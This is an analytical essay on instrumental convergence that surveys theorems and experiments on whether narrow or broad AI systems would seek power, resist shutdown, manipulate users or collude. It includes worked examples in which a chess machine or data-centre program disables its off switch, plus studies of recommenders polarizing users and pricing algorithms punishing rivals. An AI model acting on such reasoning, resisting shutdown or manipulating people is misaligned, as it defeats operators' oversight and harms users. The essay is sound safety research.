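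The most promising objection is to Gallow's assumption that an agent's desires are independent, and Gallow invites critics to propose a better distribution. An agent with independent desires could strongly prefer a world with a million paperclips to one with a million and one. People and the machines they design don't usually have goals like this. The match machine from earlier values every extra win, so any plan that keeps it playing for longer tends to score higher. Random desires could also favour losing, or winning only on certain days, and there is no reason to expect these to add up to a preference for staying on. Gallow's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that instrumental convergence follows from rationality alone, but it is much less informative about systems whose goals involve doing more of something over time.

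### When options can't be ranked

Tarsney also starts with random goals, but reaches a conclusion more favourable to instrumental convergence. Tarsney defines an agent's power in a position as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it also extends the agent's control in every direction, practically any agent with a goal will choose it, and will accept some small risk to get there.

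A dead agent can bring about only one distribution. Tarsney suggests that, with a little idealization, a living agent could bring about the same one by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power as death. Gallow avoids this conclusion by allowing agents to care about how an outcome comes about, which makes being alive and idle a different outcome from being dead, and one the agent might like less. They disagree about whether goals can include how an outcome comes about, which doesn't depend on the breadth of the agent's abilities.

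Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that some options can't be ranked by power without more information about the goal. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

An agent that likes three outcomes equally and gets nothing from the fourth only has to avoid the fourth. It prefers the first position, where it can be certain of doing so, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

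The problem matters less when an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could be better for the agent, whatever its goal, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about superhuman agents that have a good chance of gaining such power than about agents in a world like ours, where nobody can get close to it and trying is risky.

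Tarsney's condition requires breadth for taking over the world, but not for taking over a small part of it. An agent that could bring about almost anything in the real world would have to deal with governments, markets and armies, or be so good at one thing that it could ignore them. But whether power is absolute depends on which outcomes count. If the data-centre program's goals concern only which server runs which job, an administrator's password might give it near-absolute power over those outcomes. Once its operators can change the password, it also needs some control over them, and the better they can respond, the more competence it needs.

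The five analyses compare as follows:

| Analysis | Environment | Horizon | Knowledge | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Contains resources worth taking | Long enough to take and use them | How every region responds to every action | Perfect choice, but possibly with very few skills |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Offers more outcomes on one side of a choice | Reaches those outcomes | Enough to find them | One game can be enough |
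| Krakovna and Kramar | Has states the agent can keep returning to | High discount factor | The best action in unfamiliar states | Must carry over to a new situation |
| Gallow | Any | Matters when choices lead to other choices | The probability of each outcome | Perfect choice, in one domain or many |
| Tarsney | Has options that power can rank, or near-absolute power within reach | Covers the whole sequence of choices | The probability of each outcome | Enough to control the outcomes the goal concerns |

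None of these results requires an open-ended environment for an agent to seek some power. But how much power is worth seeking depends partly on whether the environment keeps offering more of it. Thorstad's criticism starts from this point.

### Thorstad's three challenges

Bostrom's sentence makes two claims, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization (certain things are useful to many agents) and Goal Pursuit (many agents would pursue them). An argument for catastrophe needs a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would pursue these things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Plenty of people want money and influence, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without trying to destroy every competitor.

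Thorstad raises three challenges to using the 2021 theorem to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The first is that the theorem supports a different claim, about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent could do both in order to save the whales. Getting rid of humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

This is a strong objection to using the theorem as an argument for catastrophe. But an agent that disables its off switch to save the whales is still pursuing an instrumental goal, and its operators would still have a problem. The theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares also deals with resources directly. Thorstad (2024) replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that their theorem doesn't take us much beyond familiar discussions of trade-offs between values. His reply is fair, because whether the agent strips the people's region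 of resources depends on how much it cares about the region compared with what it could gain.

The second challenge is that the threat may be easy to remove. Thorstad starts with an environment from the 2021 paper, in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. The theorem implies that shutdown is the least favoured of the three. Thorstad then changes the environment:

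1. Replace the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave.
2. Make Dreamland so large that it contains a renamed copy of every future available in either room.
3. Apply the theorem again. Most reward functions now favour Dreamland over both rooms.
4. Let each state in Dreamland stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep.

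Dreamland works like the screen that could freeze in nine colours, which made most reward functions favour "off". Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case people could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them similarly, but then they can no longer count states, which the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown depended on.

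The best reply takes the second option. A machine that wants to win chess matches gains nothing from Dreamland, however many kinds of sheep it could count there, because none of them is a win, so it would avoid shutdown. This reply defends the conclusion about the machine but loses some of the theorem's generality, because it relies on knowing that the goal concerns something outside Dreamland. The objection is therefore about how agents group and value states, and it applies to narrow agents as much as to broad ones.

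The third challenge is that we can't infer how an agent is motivated from facts about rearranged goals. Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the numbers, 18 make one of the crimes the best option. Neither a person's upbringing nor an AI's training assigns values at random, so it doesn't follow that Thorstad narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, or that adding more crimes to the list would make a crime more likely.

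Krakovna and Kramar have a partial answer, since they rearrange only the rewards that training leaves open, but they still need the random draw. A better reply is that instrumental convergence doesn't have to rely on random goals. The match machine has exactly the goal its designers chose, and that goal gives it a reason to protect itself. One can make the same argument about the kinds of goals developers actually want, such as finishing a project or earning money, without claiming anything about most possible goals. The argument then depends on evidence about what real systems learn, including whether they learn to value being correctable or respecting other people's property.

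All three challenges mainly concern motivation or how to count goals. A fourth, the "wise fool problem" in Thorstad's 2024 paper, also involves breadth. The problem is that many arguments describe an AI wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad doesn't expect such crude mistakes from a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

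If Thorstad is right, breadth could make a system less likely to seek power, because a system that knows enough to see more opportunities would also see reasons not to take them. The data-centre program might work out that it could use another department's servers without knowing that anyone would mind. But a system may understand a reason and not act on it, and its answers to questions are weak evidence of what it would do with tools and a job to finish. Thorstad acknowledges that people's moral motivation is imperfect too.

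### Most goals and most successful plans

Some people argue for a kind of convergence that doesn't involve counting goals. They say that if you picked a random plan from all those that would achieve something extremely difficult, such as running a human brain on a computer, carrying it out would probably kill everyone. On this view, the danger comes from the task, regardless of what kind of AI came up with the plan.

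This claim concerns most successful plans for one goal, while instrumental convergence concerns what most goals favour, so either can be true without the other. Both also need an assumption about how an AI chooses. Describing a "random" plan requires deciding how likely each plan is, perhaps by giving shorter plans more weight, and no real system has to choose plans that way. The world determines which plans would work and how much success an AI would sacrifice by rejecting the dangerous ones, but whether it rejects them depends on the AI.

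A defender could reply that if dangerous plans vastly outnumber safe ones, an AI would have to be quite selective to avoid them, and developers may not know how to make it that selective. This reply is most plausible for very ambitious tasks, where a plan might need new technology, a lot of money and the cooperation of many people. An AI would probably need broad competence to find and carry out such a plan. For ordinary tasks, harmless plans are easy to find, but a goal can still favour interference.

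Suppose the match machine needs to win only one game out of ten. If it just plays chess, it succeeds 88% of the time, even with the 0.3 chance that its operator switches it off after the first game. If it gives up the first game and reliably disables the switch, it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. A machine that accepts any plan with at least an 85% chance of success could leave the switch alone, while one that always picks the plan with the best chance would disable it.

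## Whether long-range planning over a rich world model already requires generality

The two answers disagree only about systems that plan far ahead with a rich world model but are not broadly competent. If nobody could build such a system, the two answers would agree about every system that could be built. The data-centre program is meant to be an example, but describing it doesn't show that it could exist.

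This question is difficult partly because "world model" has no settled meaning. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use the term for models that predict how an environment will change, for video generators and for learned simulators, none of which has to capture every aspect of the environment. The formal work on this question defines a world model more narrowly, as an estimate of the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action.

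### From many goals to a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, investigate whether an agent can become good at many goals without learning how its environment works. They use a Markov decision process with goals instead of rewards. In their example, a maintenance robot has to either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a sequence of subgoals, because each step has to produce the right result before the next one begins. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

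For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is between 0 and 1. For example, if δ is 0.2 and a perfect agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's design or training, or about whether it plans.

They prove that an observer can recover a world model from such an agent just by giving it goals and watching what it does. Suppose the data-centre program can send a restart command to a crashed server, and the command works 70% of the time. A simplified version of their method would find this figure as follows:

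1. Give the program a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press a left-hand button and then get at most six successes in ten restarts, or press a right-hand button and then get at least seven.
2. See which button it presses. The right-hand option has a 65% chance of success and the left-hand one has 35%, so a competent program presses the right-hand button.
3. Change the options to at most seven successes or at least eight. The left-hand option now has a 62% chance, so the program switches to the left-hand button.
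4. Infer from the switch that seven successes in ten is typical, and that the command therefore works about 70% of the time.

The program never states a probability, but its choices depend on one. Deeper goals leave room for more trials, so they give a more accurate estimate. If P is the true probability of a move from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

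For a perfect agent and a P of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. For an agent with a δ of 0.5, which may succeed only half as often as a perfect one, guaranteeing the 0.1 bound requires an n of 101. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate world model if the goals it sometimes achieves are long enough.

The result is different for an agent that looks only one step ahead. If it restarts a crashed server instead of waiting, we can infer that restarting is at least as likely to help as waiting, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect one-step behaviour puts no useful bounds on these probabilities. A one-step agent therefore doesn't need a world model, although it might have one.

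### What the theorem means by "general"

In this theorem, "general" means good at achieving many goals in one environment. The environment can be tiny, and Richens and colleagues use one with 20 states in their experiment. A data-centre program that could put any server into any condition, in any order, would count as general even if it had no information about the world outside the building.

The agent doesn't have to be good at every goal, because the proof uses only about n of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also shows that agents less general than those in the original theorem contain enough information to recover a model, and extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random.

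All these results show that competence implies a world model. To show that the planning answer amounts to the breadth answer, we would need to prove that a world model and a long horizon imply broad competence. A world model could be necessary for competence without being sufficient for it.

Even in the direction that Richens and colleagues prove, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent has the parts of a world model that matter most for instrumental convergence. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out an "off" state that the agent can never leave. It also allows the agent to be ignorant of rare events. Suppose the operator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching the program off at each step, and someone later switches it back on. For a perfect agent with an n of 51, the error in this probability could be as large as 0.006, six times the probability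 itself. The agent could meet the theorem's requirements while assuming that shutdown never happens.

An earlier theorem concerns changes to the environment instead of new goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what.

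For example, suppose a server fault and a warning light always appear at the same step. A program can predict both and plan around them without modeling which causes the other. But if an engineer disconnects the light, only a program that models the fault as the cause of the light can work out that faults will continue. Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. A program that plans to keep itself running may need this extra knowledge if its operators respond by rewiring the off switch. This still shows only that flexible agents need good models, not that an agent with a good model will be flexible.

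### Shared subgoals and general-purpose search

Richens and colleagues also argue something close to the converse, that anyone with an accurate world model can use it to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal without further experience of the environment. A long-range planner with such a model might therefore seem to be general already, and to look specialised only because of its present goal.

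This is true in principle, but calculating the policy can be extremely hard. The rules of chess are a perfect model of the game, and a person can learn them in an afternoon without becoming a good player. A model also helps only with goals it can represent. A perfect model of the data centre might let the program pursue any goal about servers, but it wouldn't help it play draughts.

A more ambitious argument rests on what different tasks have in common. The pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2022), in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, begins with the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which every problem-solving method does equally well when averaged over all possible tasks. A program that adds correctly would score well on a normal arithmetic test but badly on one that took away a point for each correct answer. Tests of the second kind hardly ever come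 up in practice. Real tasks share many subtasks, so a system that does these subtasks well can serve many different ends.

On this view, instrumental convergence and general intelligence have the same source. The skills for getting money, information and computing power are as widely useful as those resources themselves. A planner that learned to get all three in pursuit of one goal would already have much of what it needed for other goals. Tailcalled adds that these skills also make AI valuable to its users, since an AI that can earn money is more useful than one that can't.

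General-purpose search, which John Wentworth has also worked on, would tie long-range planning even more closely to generality. It takes a goal and a model and returns a plan. Tailcalled suggests that efficient versions reason about abstract constraints instead of trying one complete plan after another. For example, a person planning a trip has limited time and money whether they are visiting a friend or a museum. Once a system can reason about those constraints, it can plan for a new destination with very little extra work.

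A system can use a general search procedure without being broadly competent. AlphaZero uses one search method for three games, but each trained copy plays only one of them. The procedure can be used to pursue any goal that its model can express, so the system's breadth depends on what the model covers and how accurate its predictions are.

The shared-subtask argument explains why general intelligence is possible and why developers would want it, but it doesn't show that every long-range planner has it. A system can be good at one widely useful subtask and hopeless at the rest. The data-centre program might be excellent at finding spare computing power, which almost any AI could use, and still be unable to earn money or persuade anyone.

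A commenter, Logan Zoellner, raises a related objection using the example of a system that has to factor large numbers and win at Go. Instrumental convergence would help this system little, because it would run as a program with no outside resources to acquire. Zoellner thinks general intelligence is possible because our universe favours simple explanations, not because tasks share subgoals. Tailcalled replies that Go positions have plenty in common, such as the forced sequences of moves called ladders. Tailcalled also accepts that programs for Go and for factoring use basically different methods, although both benefit from computing power. On this view, two narrow systems could share an instrumental goal without sharing the skills they need for their main tasks.

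Another commenter, Erik Jenner, points out that needing some resources is different from wanting as many as possible. An AI that designs tiny machines may need laboratory equipment and computing power, and stopping humans from interfering might further improve its chances of success. But developers can want it to obtain the equipment and computing power without wanting it to stop humans from interfering. So even if useful AI has to be good at getting resources, it doesn't necessarily have to protect itself from its operators.

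### Building a planner with gaps in its knowledge

The data-centre program can have everything it needs in a very small model. Suppose it represents only four things:

- whether its own server is on or off
- whether the technician is away, on shift or standing at the server
- which of ten bands the remaining budget falls into
- how many spare servers there are, from 0 to 19

These combine into 2 × 3 × 10 × 20, or 1,200, states, few enough for an ordinary computer to plan years ahead. The model includes the system itself, its operator, money and outside computers, so the program could compare a plan that keeps its server running with one that doesn't. The program still couldn't hold a conversation or predict what the technician would do after a family argument.

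An engineer would probably have to choose those four variables. A system that had to discover them from camera images and company emails might need far more general abilities, and would probably learn a lot about other things in the process. The model would also fail if the technician noticed something strange and responded in a way the model didn't cover, such as calling a manager. The case that long-range planning doesn't require general abilities is therefore strongest when designers supply the model and operators follow a routine, and weakest when a system must learn for itself about people who are trying to stop it.

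But a system with an inaccurate model can still have a reason to interfere with its off switch. In a fifty-game match, suppose the match machine can give up the first game for a 0.5 chance of disabling its switch, and that a failed attempt has no further consequences. Giving up the game raises its expected number of wins if the chance of shutdown is above about 0.04. The true chance was 0.3, so the machine could underestimate it by a factor of seven and still make the same choice. A system may therefore have a reason to protect its switch even if its model is too inaccurate for it to achieve many long-range goals reliably.

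The system does need to know something about itself. According to *Instrumental convergence*, an article in LessWrong's reference section, a system won't automatically see getting more computing power, for example, as useful unless it understands that it is a program and tends to achieve more of its goals when it runs on more resources. The article treats this understanding as an advanced ability, and judged in 2016 that machine learning systems were well short of showing instrumental convergence. In the data-centre program, however, the same knowledge could be a single rule that relates the number of servers it runs on to the number of jobs it finishes.

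An experiment by Richens and colleagues gives some direct evidence that an agent can encode a good model of its whole environment and still be useless at some of the tasks the model would support. They trained agents on random paths through an environment of 20 states, using longer paths to make the agents more competent. At every depth they tested, the agents did well on average but failed completely at some goals. These failures violated the theorem's assumptions, but the observer could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error. However, the environment was extremely simple, and the experiment had no off switch.

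### Good steps in a hopeless plan

Systems much broader than the data-centre program can also have uneven abilities. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that AI models may be very good at self-contained tasks with easily checked results, such as hacking, but poor at judging how much an action would contribute to a larger plan. Such a model could succeed at a dangerous step in a plan that has no plausible chance of working.

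For example, an agent might have a 95% chance of breaking into a company's payroll system, but only a one-in-a-million chance of using that access to take control of the company. The plan would almost certainly fail, but the company would probably still have to deal with the break-in. Taylor thinks this kind of risk will come earlier than the risk from AI systems that seek power only when it makes sense, and recommends paying more attention to limiting an AI's options.

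If Taylor is right, a system can have a long planning horizon without being good at long-range planning. An agent could give great weight to what happens next year but have almost no idea how its actions today will affect those events. It might then try to get power because it overestimates its chances, whereas a better planner would see that the attempt was pointless.

Taylor, however, attributes such a model's power-seeking to reinforcement learning and to the "persona", or character, that a language model adopts, rather than to instrumental convergence. A model that plays an ambitious character might try to gain power without working out that power would help it do anything else. The argument is therefore good support for the claim that abilities can be uneven, but it doesn't show that a system with uneven abilities would have instrumental goals. For the break-in to serve an instrumental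 goal, the model would have to choose it because it expected the access to be useful, even if that expectation was foolish.

### Varied training as a separate cause

Breadth could matter during training even if a finished system doesn't need it. Practice in any environment improves a strategy that works in all of them, but a strategy that works in only one environment improves only with practice there.

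Suppose a system gets 10,000 practice sessions in a single environment. It can use all 10,000 to practice both a trick that works only there and a strategy that works everywhere. If developers instead divide the sessions equally among 100 environments, each local trick gets 100 sessions and the general strategy still gets 10,000. Even if the system learns the general strategy ten times more slowly per session, it will learn that strategy much better than any local trick, whereas in the single environment it would have learned the trick better.

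*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more careful theory of this kind of competition. Its mathematical framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, or pursuing whatever earns the reward, such as a grader's approval, instead of the task the developers intended.

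An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, makes a similar prediction. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when the starting probability and the variety are both on logarithmic scales. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it can therefore still dominate, but the variety required is multiplied by some fixed factor. The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an effect that vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce on the open model Olmo 3.

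Applying the prediction to instrumental convergence takes a further step, because reward-seeking differs from power-seeking. Gathering resources or avoiding shutdown would have the same advantage as reward-seeking only if it brought reward in many of the training environments. If none of the environments contained anything worth gathering or let the system affect its own shutdown, adding more like them wouldn't favour either behaviour. Varied training would also favour harmless skills that work in many environments, such as arithmetic.

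Where the conditions hold, varied training could produce instrumental goals in a system that remains narrow. Developers could train the data-centre program in a thousand simulated data centres, each with different equipment, staff and workloads. If staying switched on helped it finish more jobs in nearly all of them, training would favour a general strategy for staying on over a separate one for each data centre. The program would still be competent only at running data centres. A program trained on a thousand unrelated tasks would be far broader, but it might learn nothing about protecting itself if every task ended before shutdown could affect the result.

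## Evidence from narrow learning systems

The data-centre program is hypothetical, but researchers have trained many real systems that can do only one thing. Some learned to keep an episode running, take control of objects, or change how the people and programs around them behaved, although they weren't directly rewarded for doing so.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define an instrumental goal in a way that suits narrow learning systems. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its expected reward. This definition doesn't require the agent to plan or to have an explicit model of its surroundings.

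### Survival and resources in games

An agent that learns to score points in a video game usually learns to keep its character alive too, even if the designers don't deduct points for dying. But when Pac-Man dies, the program that controls him isn't shut down. In training, it usually starts another game straight away. An agent that avoids ghosts has learned to avoid certain states of the game, which is no evidence that it would protect the computer it runs on.

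OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is more informative, because the agents learned to control objects that earned no reward in themselves. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, two ramps and up to nine boxes. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders scored 1 at each step if they were all out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. Each game lasted 240 steps, but for the first 96 the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored.

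The only other reward was a penalty for going too far outside the play area. At first, the seekers just chased the hiders, but over hundreds of millions of games both teams learned to use the objects:

1. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them.
2. After another 75 million, the seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
3. About 10 million games later, the hiders started dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they built a shelter.
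4. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow.
5. The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well.

Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it, so once the hiders locked a ramp, the seekers couldn't use it for the rest of the game. The hiders had no use for a ramp at the edge of the play area and benefited only from denying it to the seekers.

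The horizon was long compared with the game. The discount factor was 0.998, so at the start of the game a reward 96 steps away counted for about 83% as much as an immediate one. With a factor of 0.95, it would have counted for less than 1% as much, and the hiders would have had almost no reason to start building at once. Baker and colleagues used only one discount factor, so they did not test this prediction.

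The agents could observe the other agents in view, the position, speed and size of visible objects, the distance to nearby obstacles, and the remaining preparation time. They had some memory of what they had seen, but they didn't search through possible futures. They learned by trial and error, which reinforced whatever had worked better than expected.

In a variant of the game, the hiders lost points whenever the seekers collected food. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and then walled them in with boxes. This resembles the concern that an AI might disable anyone who could interfere with it, although the hiders only had to push the seekers and boxes around.

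Varied training seems to have helped. When Baker and colleagues randomized the walls, boxes, team sizes and starting positions, the agents went through six stages, counting the initial chase. They went through four when there were no walls, and two when there were no walls and only one hider. This fits the prediction that more variety favours strategies that work in many environments, even when they all belong to one domain. But walls also give hiders something to build against, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

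The agents remained very narrow. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks in the same simulated world, with some further training on each. The agents did better than the comparison agents on three. On a fourth, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, despite having built shelters in millions of games.

The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that AI systems already try to keep their options open. That description fits some of the behaviour better than the rest. For example, a hider that locks three boxes around itself gives up most other uses for them. The experiment is better evidence that agents will take control of resources, and deny them to opponents, when this helps them win.

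### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender system chooses which articles or videos to show someone, often to get as many clicks as possible. It can get more clicks by learning what a user likes or by changing what the user likes. This was part of Turner's worry about systems that compete for attention, and researchers have tested it in simulations.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender that recommended 30 articles in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user had a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Seeing right-wing articles made left-wing users more likely to click left-wing ones, up to a 75% chance, and seeing left-wing articles made right-wing users more likely to click right-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect loosely on research showing that exposure to opposing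 views can increase polarization.

Because of this effect, the recommender can get more clicks by annoying people first and pleasing them later. Suppose that eight right-wing articles raise the left-wing user's chance of clicking a left-wing article to 70%. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average, while eight right-wing articles followed by 22 left-wing ones would get 16.2. In a series of 16 articles, both strategies would get 6.4, so polarizing the user would increase clicks only in a longer series.

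The recommender learned roughly this strategy, spending the first quarter of the series finding out which side the user was on, most of the second quarter showing articles from the other side, and the second half showing articles the user now preferred. It also did this to simulated users who weren't in its training. It mostly recommended centrist articles to a centrist user, whom it couldn't polarize.

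The recommender learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each state. After every action, it adjusts one entry based on the result. The state consisted of six counts, the numbers of articles shown and clicked from each source. These counts have about 1.9 million possible combinations, but no count directly represents the user's opinions. The recommender could still exploit the way opinions changed because the counts helped to predict later clicks.

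A much simpler strategy, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept producing the polarizing strategy when a safer one would have done nearly as well. But the similar rewards also mean that deliberately polarizing people had little advantage in this simulation, so even a small penalty for doing so might have changed what the recommender learned.

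In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that maximized long-term engagement. Both could use the history of what users had seen and chosen. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the available content could satisfy more easily, and users with certain preferences made more predictable choices.

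| | Engagement | Value of the same content by users' initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with penalties for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got more engagement, but mostly from people whose preferences it had changed. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The short-term recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalties greatly reduced the problem without shortening the horizon, so a long horizon need not lead to manipulation if the goal penalizes it.

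In both simulations, the researchers decided how the users' preferences would change. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings have this property.

According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, large platforms including Facebook had already begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulated users' preferences in practice. Evidence that users had changed wouldn't show that long-range planning was the cause, since people also change for other reasons, and even short-sighted recommenders affect them. A more convincing test would randomly assign users to recommenders that differed only in their planning horizon.

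### When short-sighted training isn't short-sighted

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that training a recommender to maximise only the next click can fail to stop it from changing its users. They call an incentive hidden when some behaviour would improve a system's performance but the system acts as if it wouldn't. For a short-sighted recommender, the incentive to change its users may be hidden in this sense. They investigated whether a change in the training method could make the recommender act on that incentive.

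They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent should therefore cooperate if its discount factor is above 0.5, and defect if it's below. Krueger and colleagues set the factor to 0. With ordinary training, the agents nearly always defected, as intended.

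Adding population-based training, which trains many agents at once, changed the results. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-performing fifth of the agents with copies of agents from the best-performing fifth. Agents that often happened to cooperate got better rewards, because they usually benefited from having cooperated at the previous step, so the outer loop copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, especially when the intervals between copying were short.

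The agents had no model of anything. Each agent's policy was a single number, its probability of defecting, and the agent didn't observe its own previous choice. In effect, the process that selected the agents had a longer horizon than they did. Something similar could happen if a company tried out twenty short-sighted recommenders and kept the one with the most engagement after three months.

Even without an outer loop, Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 cooperated persistently in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection after defection, for a reward of −0.5. It could therefore estimate the value of cooperating to be about as high as that of defecting, although defecting always gave a better immediate reward. Future rewards played no part in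 the calculation, even though the cooperation looks like an investment in the future. Researchers who see a narrow system give up immediate reward for a later benefit should check for this kind of accident before they call the behavior instrumental.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected users' interests and which users stayed. Population-based training improved its predictions, but it also changed users faster than ordinary training did when the recommender's accuracy was above about 60%. At lower accuracies, it changed users less than ordinary training did. So a system may need a certain level of skill in its own domain before it benefits from changing its surroundings, but this is different from needing skill in other domains.

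The attempted solution was to move the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's investment would benefit a different agent. This worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation.

### Pricing algorithms that punish competitors

Competing shops can all make more money by keeping prices high, but each can gain in the short term by undercutting the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple algorithms would learn to keep prices high together.

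"Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (Calvano et al., 2020) reports experiments with Q-learning algorithms that repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, with two firms in the main version. The algorithms couldn't communicate, started with no knowledge of the market, and weren't instructed to collude. They still learned to charge prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one cut its price, the other retaliated with low prices for a limited time, and both gradually returned to high ones. With three or four firms, prices were lower but still clearly collusive.

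The threat of retaliation gives an algorithm influence over its competitor, and it works only on a competitor for which future profit matters. For example, suppose two shops each make a profit of 10 a day at high prices. A shop that undercuts the other makes 16 for one day, then 4 a day during three days of retaliation, and then 10 again. Undercutting gains 6 today and loses 6 on each of the next three days. With a daily discount factor of δ, it isn't worthwhile if:

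δ + δ² + δ³ > 1

This is true when the discount factor δ is above about 0.54. A shop with a δ of 0.3 would undercut whatever the threat, while one with a δ of 0.95 would lose far more than it gained by undercutting.

High prices alone don't show that algorithms have learned to retaliate. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, whose Q-learning algorithms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The algorithms produced less than they would in ordinary competition, which raises prices. But the effect was even larger when the algorithms were short-sighted and couldn't remember past actions, so they had no way to punish and no reason to fear punishment. Those algorithms may have failed to learn their best strategy. This is why Calvano and colleagues looked for retaliation as well as high prices.

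Each pricing algorithm learned a table of estimates for the prices it could set, given the recent prices. With ten possible prices, two firms and a memory of one round, such a table would contain only 1,000 numbers. The algorithms had no explicit model of customers, costs or competition law.

The algorithms learned slowly, typically over hundreds of thousands of rounds. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 270 years to complete 100,000 rounds. Online shops can change prices much more often, and the algorithms started raising prices long before they had finished learning. Still, Calvano and colleagues treat the speed of learning as an open question.

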